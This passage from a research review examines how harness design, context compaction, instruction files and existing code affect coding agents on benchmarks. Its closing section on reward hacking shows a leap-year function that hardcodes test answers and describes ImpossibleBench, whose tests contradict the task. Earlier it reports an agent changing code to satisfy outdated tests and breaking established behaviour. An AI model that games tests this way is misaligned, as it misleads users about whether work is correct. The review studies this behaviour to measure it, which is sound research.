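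Yang, Yu and Desell tested a more drastic restriction on two commercial products, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, by replacing all their tools with one. This tool, `execute_code`, runs Python or shell code in a session that keeps its variables between calls. Each product attempted 93 computation tasks and 100 SWE-bench repairs three times with each set of tools. Pass rates with `execute_code` alone were within about 2.5 points of those with the cheapest alternative set, and none of the differences was significant.

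The costs changed more. With `execute_code` alone, Claude Code cost 25% less on the computation tasks and Codex cost 20% less on the repairs. Codex also cost 7% less on computation and Claude Code 14% more on repairs, but both differences could be due to chance. The costs are estimated from token counts because provider caching makes real bills depend on the order of the runs.

The saving on repairs in Codex seems to come from shorter outputs, since a script can print only the part of a result that the model needs. The number of model calls per run stayed at about 18. Claude Code wrote 40% more output on repairs because it had to write a script for every edit instead of a short replacement request. Its extra cost was only 4% on the tasks it solved with all three sets of tools, so most of the extra cost came from long runs that failed. The Codex results are weaker evidence because Codex has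 no switch for disabling its editing tool. Yang, Yu and Desell could only instruct the model not to use it, although the logs contain very few violations.

### Four ways to shorten a conversation

Truncation cuts a tool result as it arrives. Fan and colleagues' harness keeps at most 24,000 characters of each one.

Rule-based removal happens later, when the conversation reaches a set size. The harness then replaces old tool results with short notes. Each note gives the number of lines removed and an instruction to reread the file or rerun the command if those lines are needed. This requires no extra model call.

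A model-written summary can replace the model's own messages as well as tool results. In Fan and colleagues' harness, the summary has headings such as goal, files touched, errors and next step, and writing it requires another model call.

Recoverable storage keeps a copy of the removed material outside the context window and gives the model a way to fetch it back.

Fan and colleagues tested four ways of managing the context: removing old results, removing them but keeping a stored copy, summarising, and a staged combination of all three. The staged method removes old results once the conversation fills 60% of the usable window and writes a summary only if the conversation still exceeds 85%. Without any of these methods, 79% of SWE-bench attempts overflowed a 32k-token window and 9% overflowed a 128k one. With them, no attempt overflowed at any window size. As overflow became less common in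 larger windows, the average gain in pass rate from managing the context fell from 35.7 points at 32k to 15.9 at 64k, 5.5 at 96k and 2.7 at 128k.

The choice of method affected cost more consistently than success rate. With a 32k window, the 550B model passed 51.4% of SWE-bench tasks at \$2.57 each using removal alone, 58.4% at \$1.25 using summaries, and 55.6% at \$1.45 using the staged combination. Removal alone let the conversation stay close to the full window, so each step sent almost as much text as the model could take. Averaged over all models and both benchmarks, the staged combination was cheapest at every window size.

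This ranking may not hold for real bills, because Fan and colleagues list a single price for input tokens, which leaves out the discount for reused text. A harness that changes an old tool result loses that discount on all the text after it.

Storing removed output so that the agent could fetch it later brought no visible gain. Removal with storage beat plain removal in 15 comparisons, lost in 14 and tied in 3. In more than half of the settings that offered the fetching tool, no run used it. A likely reason is that the agent can get the same information from the repository by rereading a file or rerunning a test, as the tool's description recommends. A stored copy would matter more for output that the agent can't reproduce, such as the log of an intermittent failure.

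### How 20,480 tokens run out

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested context management under much tighter limits, with a window of 20,480 tokens. A rough calculation shows why so small a window overflows. Suppose the instructions and task take up $P = 3{,}000$ tokens and each step adds $h = 1{,}000$, about what mini-SWE-agent added per step with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The number of steps that fit in a window of $W$ tokens is

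$$N = \frac{W - P}{h} = \frac{20{,}480 - 3{,}000}{1{,}000} \approx 17$$

Hard repairs often took several times as many steps in Liu and Han's runs. A single large tool result also takes up as much space as many steps. One result in Lewis's runs had 26,684 characters, or roughly 6,700 tokens at four characters per token. Three results of that size would overflow the context window before the agent had changed any code.

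Lewis's harness starts shortening old tool results when the prompt reaches half the context window. It keeps the four newest results whole and cuts older ones to their beginning and end, with a length limit that halves each time a result's age doubles. The large result above shrank to 512 characters, which freed enough space for about six more ordinary steps.

Lewis ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with and without this package. Without it, a run stopped when the conversation filled the context window. The package raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. At the same window size, it also raised the totals for three other models, from 22 to 53, from 32 to 54 and from 16 to 25.

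Context management may not explain the whole gain, because the package included other changes. The harness also detected stalled work, such as repeated attempts at a failed command, and prompted the model to try something else. It corrected or blocked certain faulty commands too. Judging by the logs, shortening the context probably produced most of the gain, since it operated in 140 of the 169 runs, while the response to stalled work operated in only 31. But the net gain was just 29 tasks, so those 31 runs could account for a good part of it.

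The runs with the package also used more than twice as many prompt tokens (80.7 million against 37.8 million), largely because they continued after the others had stopped. The baseline harness does nothing when the context window fills, so the comparison doesn't show that this rule works better than the automatic compaction in Claude Code or OpenCode.

With wider windows, the gain disappears:

| Window (tokens) | Solved without the package, out of 169 | Solved with it, out of 169 |
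|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

Doubling the window helped about as much as the whole package did. Lewis found the same pattern on 316 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the number solved rose from 31 to 72 with a 49,152-token window but went from 101 to 99 with the widest one. FeatureBench, a benchmark of adding features to existing projects, is a partial exception, because the average share of failing tests that the agent fixed still rose from 24% to 31% with the widest window. But complete solutions stayed at 5 out of 183, and the two runs used different versions of the harness.

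### Instructions that summaries omit

Frontier models have much larger context windows, but people also give them longer tasks. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran recent models in OpenCode on tasks such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from its documentation. They triggered compaction at context sizes from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same throughout, although the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the 160,000-token setting. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers when it compacted at 160,000 tokens, and about 0.60 from 260,000 upwards.

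No other method beat the default, in which the model summarises its own work, and some were worse for particular models. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score on research papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6's hardly changed. These scores are approximate because they come from three papers with two runs each.

An agent can lose its instructions without its score changing. In the rebuilding task, the agent must write an original implementation without copying the original program or using the internet. OpenCode's summary replaces the whole conversation, including the task description. On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summarising prompt includes an instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted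 2.7. Part of the increase between the first and tenth summaries may come from the mix of models, since only runs that compact many times reach a tenth summary, and runs with the GPT models, which omit more rules, often do.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real Claude Code sessions in which users had given a total of 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. This makes sense, because the agent can see from the code what it is building, but not what it was told to leave alone.

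Fan and colleagues' harness prevents some of this loss by never summarising the system prompt or the original task, but this wouldn't protect instructions the user gives later.

Training may also improve summaries. *CompactionRL* (2026) includes compaction in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The paper reports higher scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 than with ordinary training, but those scores don't measure whether the summaries keep the user's rules.

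### Plans

In Fan and colleagues' harness, a plan is a to-do list that the model maintains through a tool called `update_plan`. The instructions tell the model to write the list before doing anything else and to keep exactly one item in progress. The harness stores the list outside the conversation and inserts the current version before every step, so compaction doesn't remove the plan and old versions don't accumulate.

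On SWE-bench Verified, with a 128k window, turning planning on had these effects:

| Model | Pass rate | Cost per task | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | \$0.02 → \$0.09 | 5 → 40 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | \$0.25 → \$0.34 | 27 → 33 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | \$3.31 → \$2.33 | 108 → 74 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | \$4.65 → \$3.14 | 68 → 53 |

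Planning helped the weakest model mainly by keeping it from stopping too early. Without planning, 69% of its runs ended without an edit, compared with 28% with planning. A simple reminder to continue might have much the same effect with less overhead, but Fan and colleagues didn't test one. The 120B model didn't get this benefit, and more of its runs ended without an edit when planning was on.

For the two strongest models, planning cut the cost by about 30% and hardly changed the pass rate. Most of the steps saved were checks after an edit. Fan and colleagues call these checks redundant, which is fair if the hidden tests are the measure, but some might have caught faults that the tests don't cover. The saving also varies with the task. On Terminal-Bench, planning cut Mistral's cost by 40% and the 550B model's by only 4%.

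An open-ended request, unlike a benchmark task, does not specify what the agent must deliver, so a plan can also change how much the agent builds. *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), by an engineer at Anthropic, describes a separate planning agent that expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Without it, the coding agent started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features. The engineer observed this in their own trials and reports no feature counts or repeated runs.

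### Work that outlasts a session

Compaction keeps one conversation going, but a new session starts with an empty context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness that uses files to carry work across sessions. In the first session, an initialising agent turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a feature list, a progress file, a setup script and a Git repository with a first commit. In each later session, a coding agent uses these files to resume the work, makes some progress and leaves the project in a clean state for the next session.

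These files act as external memory. The feature list shows what the finished product must do and which features already pass their tests, so the agent is less likely to mistake a half-built application for a complete one. According to AI Engineer's account of a talk by Anthropic staff, the team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it in that form. The progress file records what earlier sessions did. Commits preserve the code at each stage, so the agent can see what changed and undo a bad edit.

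According to a CSDN article comparing the two companies' methods, OpenAI also keeps execution plans and decision logs in the repository for Codex. Osmani says in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working version of the basic pattern in an evening with a shell script and a JSON file.

According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Anthropic designed its files to prevent incomplete features, duplicated work and agents that declare a project finished too early. The evidence that the files prevent these problems comes from engineers' observations, not a controlled comparison.

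The same is true of context resets, in which the harness clears the context window and starts a fresh agent with a handoff file. Anthropic's engineers introduced them because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end its work too early as its window filled, even with compaction. They dropped the resets after Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, but they didn't publish how often either model ended early.

Anthropic recorded costs and running times when it compared a single agent with a harness whose separate planning, coding and testing agents communicated through files. Both were asked to build a program for making video games. The harness cost over 20 times as much as the single agent. The game in the harness's program was playable, while the one in the single agent's program didn't respond to the controls. Each setup ran only once and the two differed in several ways, so the trial can't show how much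 the files contributed.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes a more complete form of storage, a log of every event in a session, which the harness keeps outside the context window. If the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and resume. In Anthropic's measurements, the median wait for the first output fell by roughly 60% because sessions no longer had to start a container before the model could respond. This speedup doesn't show that access to the log improves the agent's work.

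Salle and colleagues come closer to testing that by saving the full conversation to a file before each compaction and telling the agent where to find it. Scores did not improve. Ordinary project files may be more useful as memory. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about the same whether compaction came early or late when it rebuilt programs, a task in which nearly all the progress is in the source code.

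## How do existing code and instruction files steer an agent?

Source code preserves an agent's progress, along with earlier programmers' choices, usually without the reasons for them. At OpenAI, Lopopolo observed that Codex copies the patterns it finds in a repository. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong this tendency is and what it takes to override it.

### Numeric or string identifiers

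Their main example is a small Python web service for managing tasks. The agent has to add an endpoint (an address that other programs can call) that returns a single task. The reply must include the task's identifier, which can be a number (`"id": 1`) or a string (`"id": "1"`). The hidden tests accept both, so the pass rate doesn't show which one the agent chose. A separate program inspects the code and records the choice.

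The service has six existing endpoints, each in its own file. Three handle tasks, the resource the agent is extending, and three handle projects, a related resource. Zhu and colleagues could rewrite the identifier in any of these files and leave the rest alone, which let them control the precedent the agent would find. They did the same for five other choices, such as whether to name a field `project_id` or `projectId`. The full study has 5,625 trials with four agents: Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol in Codex.

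When Zhu and colleagues removed all six endpoints, the agents had nothing to copy and made the same default choice in 359 of 360 trials. For identifiers, that default was a number. The researchers then put the endpoints back, all written with the opposite choice, and the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials. An agent's behaviour in an empty project is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in an established one.

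The prompt in this second stage included an instruction to follow the conventions of the existing code. Many projects give contributors the same instruction, so the setup is realistic, but the result partly measures whether the agents obey the prompt.

When the files disagreed, the agents had to work out for themselves which code to treat as the convention. This table gives the share of trials in which they adopted a pattern, depending on where it appeared:

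| Files with the pattern | Task files | Project files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 21% | 0% |
| 2 of 3 | 49% | 0% |
| 3 of 3 | 96% | 4% |

In each column, all the remaining files used the opposite pattern. The 13 exceptions to the 96% all involved the two Claude models and a single choice, whether to wrap the reply in an outer `data` field. The 4% is also 13 trials. In seven of them, the project files used the pattern the agents prefer by default, so the agents may not have been copying those files at all.

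Sonnet had the project files in its context in all 45 trials where some of them contained string identifiers, and in 22 of those trials it discussed the conflict before following the task files anyway. So the agents did not simply overlook the project files. A team that changes a convention in one part of its code shouldn't expect agents to carry the change into another part.

Even among the task files, an example's influence depended on which file it was in. With GPT-6 Sol, moving two string examples to different files raised adoption from 0 of 15 trials to 15 of 15. With Sonnet, one example of the `projectId` style in the file that lists tasks led to adoption in 11 of 15 trials, while two examples in the other two files led to none. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why the listing file matters so much, but it may be because listing tasks is the existing operation closest to fetching one.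 Placement had no detectable effect on Opus in the one setting they tested.

Agents also preferred nearby code in four open-source projects in Python, Go and TypeScript. They followed the local style of error handling in all 945 working solutions that the researchers could classify, and the local reply format in 355 of 417. The exceptions were unevenly spread. In the Go project, Sonnet never used the outer `data` field in 30 attempts, although every local handler did.

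### A written rule or a code example

A team may want new code to differ from old code. Zhu and colleagues made all six endpoints conflict with the version they wanted, then tried to redirect two of the agents, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol, on two of the choices. Without guidance, none of 60 trials produced the desired version. With a code snippet showing that version, 38 of 60 trials succeeded, and with a written rule, 59 of 60 did. A trial counted as a success only if the code used the desired version and passed the tests.

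GPT-6 Sol followed the snippet in all 30 of its trials, but Sonnet followed it in 8 of 30, and never for identifiers. Sonnet apparently treated the snippet as one more example alongside the six in the repository.

Unlike the snippet, the written rule described the desired version in words and stated that the instruction took precedence over the existing code. A snippet with the same statement of priority might have worked equally well, but the experiment did not include one. A team that wants new code to depart from the old should say so explicitly.

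The rule worked equally well in the task description and in the instruction file, with 60 successes out of 60 for each. In the four open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file raised success from 0 of 120 trials to 117 of 120.

### Clean and messy versions of the same code

Zhu and colleagues' alternatives were all reasonable code. Real repositories also contain functions hundreds of lines long, duplicated logic and misleading names, which might make agents fail more often. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) tested this with six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair behave the same way and use the same libraries, but one has far fewer of the problems that SonarQube, a code-checking program, reports.

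Agents built the pairs of clean and messy repositories. They degraded three clean repositories by merging helper functions into their callers, copying logic and adding dead code, and they cleaned up three messy ones by working through the issues SonarQube reported. They reran the tests after the changes to check that the code's behaviour had not changed.

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version of the code, clean and messy, for 660 trials in all. It passed an average of 91.3% of hidden tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code. On clean code, it used 7.1% fewer input tokens and 8.5% fewer output tokens, and it returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

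The reduction in token use is small compared with the noise. Six of the tasks were controls in code that was identical in both versions, and on those the agent used 3.8% more input tokens in the clean repository. On the other 27 tasks, the agent used fewer tokens with clean code in 16 cases and more in 11. When the agent repeated a task ten times on the same version, the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest. The drop in revisits is more convincing because it occurred in all six pairs, although it ranged from 7% to 69%.

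Two tasks help explain the mixed results on tokens. In a library for reading Java bytecode, the cleanup replaced two very long functions with short ones that call about ten named helpers each. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it used 35% fewer input tokens. In a service for launching jobs, the cleanup added helpers around the central logic but left that logic as complicated as before. The agent had more places to read and used 8% more input tokens. Splitting up code seems to save tokens when the agent can use the new names to find the code it needs.

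Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube. They used SonarQube to define cleanliness, chose the repositories and designed the tasks, so the 7% result is worth replicating independently. The unchanged success rate is easier to trust, since a company that sells code-quality tools would presumably have preferred a gain. But both results come from one model in one harness, and a weaker model might fail on messy code that Sonnet 4.6 can handle.

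### Do instruction files raise the pass rate?

Developers can also guide the agent directly, in AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The median set of instructions in an open-source project has 818 words, according to the census *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026). On average, about half of the statements are rules, 30% describe the project and the rest are references such as commands and pointers.

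Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether such files help agents solve tasks. They used 300 SWE-bench tasks, from popular projects without an instruction file, and built 138 new ones from 12 less-known Python projects whose developers had written one. Each agent attempted every task once without a file and once with a file generated by its own setup command. On the new tasks, it also made an attempt with the developers' file. These are the pass rates on the new tasks:

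| Model and harness | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2, Codex | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini, Codex | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder, Qwen Code | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the developers' files raised the pass rate by 2.4 points compared with no file, and the generated files lowered it by about 2. Either difference could easily be chance. The developers' files beat the generated ones by about 4 points (the paper gives the relative difference, 7%). If the two kinds of file worked equally well, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. This is suggestive but not strong evidence, because it is one of four comparisons. On the SWE-bench tasks, generated files made almost no difference.

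The cost increase is much clearer. Generated files raised the average cost by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. Agents followed the instructions in the files, which probably explains more of the increase than the extra text in the prompt does, since cost showed no clear relation to file length. When a file mentioned `uv`, a Python package manager, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't. Agents given instruction files also ran more tests and read more files. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing instructions from generated files and reran GPT-5.2, its cost fell by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench, without a significant change in the pass rate.

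Project overviews in instruction files did little to help agents find relevant files faster. Most of the tested instruction files had an overview, which guides often recommend for this purpose, but agents generally took about as many steps to reach the first relevant file as they did without an instruction file. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps, partly because it searched for the instruction file, which was already in its prompt.

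The overviews seem to fail because they repeat what the agent can read elsewhere. After generating the files, Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the rest of the documentation from the repositories and reran three of the four agents. This time the generated files raised the pass rate by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' own files. A team with almost no documentation may therefore gain from a generated file, although a proper README would presumably help the agent just as well and help the team's programmers too.

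### A null result and its limits

A non-significant difference doesn't prove that instruction files have no effect. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tried to put an upper limit on the effect with an equivalence test. While an ordinary test checks whether the data rule out a difference of zero, an equivalence test checks whether they rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin. They do if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin.

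Khatri ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, from three Python repositories, repeating each task three times per condition. Three runs could not be graded, which left 288. The agent received no instruction file, the full AGENTS.md in its prompt, or a set of topic files that it could look up when needed:

| Agent | No file | Full AGENTS.md | Topic files |
|---|---|---|---|
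| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

The equivalence tests put every difference below 10 points for Claude Code and below 15 for Codex, but these limits are weak evidence that the differences are small. In Khatri's simulation, a study with 17 tasks would detect a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time, and detecting 10 points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. The confidence intervals are probably narrow because the agent either passed or failed most tasks every time, whatever it had been given. Such tasks contribute a difference of zero, but they provide little evidence about tasks that the agent could either pass or fail. Khatri therefore calls the limits descriptive.

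Together, the two studies make a large general gain unlikely for well-described Python tasks. A gain of a few points from a good file, like the 2.4 in Gloaguen and colleagues' data, is still possible.

Khatri also read the failures that came closest to passing. One task required refreshing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, the agent built the whole required optimisation but introduced a subtle bug. General conventions in an instruction file would not have prevented either mistake. When Khatri reran two near-misses on both agents, adding the real files never made a failing task pass.

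The evidence on cost is less consistent. Khatri found no change in cost for Codex, but cites an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md reduced running time and output tokens. Khatri suggests that the earlier studies disagree because one tested OpenAI's agent and the other Anthropic's. This explanation can't be right as it stands, because Gloaguen and colleagues tested agents from both companies and found higher costs for each.

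### How a file can change conduct alone

Suppose an instruction file turns a share $g$ of tasks from failures into passes and a share $l$ from passes into failures. The pass rate then changes by

$$\Delta = g - l$$

A line in the file adds to $g$ only if the agent would have failed without it, the line supplies what was missing and the hidden tests check the result. Most lines don't meet all three conditions. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison of rules and snippets, 238 of 240 trials passed the functional tests, including nearly all of those without guidance. The rule reliably changed the form of the identifiers, but it had almost no failures to fix.

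Other lines change how the agent reaches the same result. The AGENTS.md in one of Khatri's repositories includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code started the full suite 3.7 times per run without the file, 2.4 times with the file in its prompt and 1.7 times with the topic files. With either kind of guidance, runs took about 24% less time. The effect is plausible but not established, because Khatri noticed it only after looking through the results, it rests on five tasks, and Codex showed no such reduction in time.

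An outdated line can add work that is just as hard to notice. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) studied pyflow, a program whose AGENTS.md still gave the old location of some tests after the developers had moved them. Agents used the old location in 78 of 80 runs, and the test command found no tests there. But agents often sent the output through `tail`, which prints only the last lines and then reports its own success, so the failed command looked successful to the harness. In 19 of 40 runs with Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its repair ran no tests.

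Sonnet needed about two extra tool calls per run but still nearly always fixed the bug. In 732 runs on this and two other repositories, no agent corrected its instruction file, so the outdated line would still be there in later sessions. The other two outdated lines caused no detectable extra work. One named a code location that the tasks didn't require, and no agent went there.

### When the file and the code disagree

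A command with a wrong path produces an error or an empty result, which gives the agent a chance to recover, but an outdated rule about coding style produces no such signal. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another, for example `print` instead of a logging library. When Claude Code and Codex added a feature, 90.1% of their choices followed the instruction file.

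Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs. In 17 of those 20, the project's original tests then failed. $l$ is no longer zero here.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The harness presents the instruction file as an instruction, while the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output lower priority so that text hidden in a file or web page can't take control of the agent. Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file giving existing code precedence over documentation when the two disagree. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and every run passed its tests. This result fits their explanation, but it also fits the simpler explanation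 that agents obey whichever instruction addresses the situation most directly. Delivering the same sentence as tool output would help distinguish the two.

Agents follow instructions less reliably in everyday projects than in these experiments. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 checkable instructions with real commits by agents and found average compliance of 59.8%, ranging from 0% to 100% for individual instructions. Compliance with Zhu and colleagues' single rule was near-perfect. The difference may be because real files contain many rules, some of them out of date.

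Rearranging the instruction file is unlikely to help much. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment with 1,650 Claude Code sessions that found no detectable effect of file structure on compliance. It also cites ContextCov, a tool that turns rules from AGENTS.md into automatic checks. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% with the same rules only in the prompt. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that a missed instruction may go unnoticed without such a check.

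### What belongs in an instruction file

Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what the agent needs and can't find in the existing documentation. In the date library from the first section, for example, nothing in the code records why American dates stay month-first, so a line such as "the American parser stays month-first because customers depend on it" would be worth including. A list of the library's folders would mostly repeat what the agent can print with one command.

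Teams have reason to think before instructing agents to test more, because agents will probably comply and the extra testing will cost money. It may be worth the money where a missed fault is expensive, since the hidden tests in these studies wouldn't catch every fault that a more careful agent avoids. A one-line warning that the test suite is slow may save hours.

Outdated lines in an instruction file need correcting, and deleting them does not always work as well. When pyflow's instruction file had no test command, Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests, so it used as many tool calls as it did with the wrong command.

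Xu and Wu's sentence telling the agent to prefer the code is useful where nobody maintains the instruction file, but it could undo a deliberate change of convention. For example, a team's instruction file may call for string identifiers in new endpoints while the old ones still send numbers. An agent told to prefer the code might keep sending numbers. Nobody has tested an instruction to prefer the code together with a rule that deliberately departs from it. It seems safest for the new rule to state that it is meant to depart from existing code, as Zhu and colleagues' rule did.

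### Twenty requests in a row

These experiments start from a repository that people prepared and stop after one task. In ordinary use, each request starts from the code the previous one left. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured how faults accumulate. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. The agent receives each request in a fresh conversation and builds on its own earlier code. After every request, hidden tests check both the new and the previously established behaviour, but the agent never learns the result.

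Ten models running in mini-SWE-agent completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time, but on average they completed 51% of chains of requests. Completion rates for chains ranged from 39.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. A chain counts as completed if its final code passes all the hidden tests, even if the agent had to repair something that broke along the way.

The fall from 95% to 51% looks like strong evidence that agents struggle with their own earlier code, but simple arithmetic explains much of it. If each request had an independent 95% chance of success, the chance of getting through all 20 without a fault would be

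$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

The observed share of fault-free chains was about 39%. This figure can't show whether faults make later requests harder, because it counts only chains with no faults.

Better evidence comes from giving agents the same request on different starting code. When the earlier code had passed all its tests, agents did almost as well on their own code as on the developers', succeeding about 1 percentage point less often. But when an agent's work on the previous request had left an undetected fault, the next request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same request on the developers' code.

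Faults also tend to persist, as agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed, depending on the model. Across the first attempts of all ten models, 8.6% of requests resulted in a new failure, and another 18.3% caused no new failure but left an old one unrepaired.

Many of the faults were regressions, in which carrying out a request breaks something that worked before. The share of attempts with at least one regression ranged from 22.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 42.8% for Kimi K3. Cuadron and Gupta trace two regressions in detail, chosen because they are easy to follow.

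In the first, GPT-5.6 was working on a library for command-line programs. Request 8 had added three decorators, which are labels placed above a function to give it extra behaviour, and each could register a command on its own. Request 9 asked for them to work together on one function. The agent saw in the version history that the decorators had been added only in the previous commit. The history did not record whether anyone depended on them, but the agent concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve and changed two of them so that they no longer registered a command on their own. Its own tests passed, and the fault remained until the end of the chain.

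The second began with outdated tests. Claude Fable 5 was asked only to add a function for writing lists, but it noticed two failing tests for a different function. An earlier request had changed that function's correct output, and the old tests were still in the repository. The agent changed the function to pass them, which broke behaviour that two earlier requests had established. This is partly an artefact of the benchmark, which applies the updated tests only in the grader, whereas a developer would normally have committed them with the change. Even so, an outdated test can mislead an agent in much the same way as an outdated line in AGENTS.md.

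Cuadron and Gupta also checked whether a different harness would prevent such failures. They ran four of the models in three other harnesses on 58 of the chains, with one attempt for each combination. These are the numbers of completed chains:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Codex | OpenHands | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 | 31 | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 28 | 32 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 30 | 27 | 28 | 22 |
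| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 | 15 | 22 | 24 |

No alternative harness raised success for any model. Seven of the twelve differences could be chance, but the other five are losses. GLM-5.3-Flash completed fewer than half as many chains in Codex as in mini-SWE-agent, and it broke working behaviour in 62% of chains rather than 26%. A poor match between model and harness can therefore do real damage over a long series of requests. When an attempt failed in both mini-SWE-agent and another harness, it first failed at the same request in 139 of 264 cases, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in particular requests.

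The agent could not learn from any of these harnesses that its work had failed the hidden tests. When Cuadron and Gupta gave it only that information after each failed request, along with one chance to repair the code, average completion rose from 51% to 59%.

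## How do tests and access to answers change what an agent does?

Cuadron and Gupta's agents completed more chains once they could learn that a request had failed its hidden tests. Tests help an agent by giving it feedback. The agent runs the test, reads the failure and corrects the code. But an agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating, whether or not there is any sign of intent.

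Suppose the date library needs a function that recognises leap years. The agent can see three tests, which say that 2000 and 2024 are leap years and 2023 is not. This function passes all three by listing the answers:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return {2000: True, 2023: False, 2024: True}[year]
```

A hidden test for 1900 makes the function crash, because 1900 isn't in the list. An honest mistake, such as the rule `year % 4 == 0`, can also pass the three visible cases but fail the hidden one, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is therefore not proof of cheating, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out.

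If shown the fourth test, an agent that had made the honest mistake would probably discover the rule about centuries, while an agent whose function lists answers would only need to add a fourth entry.

### Testing after the last edit

Dan and colleagues looked for signs that feedback helps in their 5,778 runs of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling. With all three models, the odds of solving a task were roughly twice as high when the agent ran a test after its last edit. Odds are successes divided by failures, so doubling the odds does not double the pass rate. For example, if runs without a final test passed 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1), runs with twice those odds would pass about 95% of the time, with roughly half as many failures.

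The analysis held the harness, programming language and run length constant. A harness that both encourages testing and solves more tasks, for example, therefore cannot explain the result.

This is still an association, because the agents decided when to test. An agent that has found the solution will often run the tests again to confirm it, while one that is stuck may still be editing when its 50 minutes run out, so the state of the work determines whether there is a final test. A project whose tests are hard to run could also be hard to repair correctly.

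Measuring the effect of a final test would require an experiment that forces one in randomly chosen runs and leaves the others alone. The closest evidence so far comes from Gloaguen and colleagues, who removed testing instructions from generated files. This cut GPT-5.2's costs without significantly changing its pass rate, which is some reason to doubt that extra testing has a large effect, though the agent could still test without being told to.

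### Tasks with no honest solution

Feedback can encourage cheating as well as better code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures both by altering existing benchmarks so that the tests contradict the task. It uses 349 repairs from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles that usually need a single function.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote two altered versions of each task. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong value. For example, a test in the date library might require 2023 to be a leap year. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it. For the repair tasks, Zhong and colleagues then checked that both the unrepaired code and the developers' own fix failed the altered tests.

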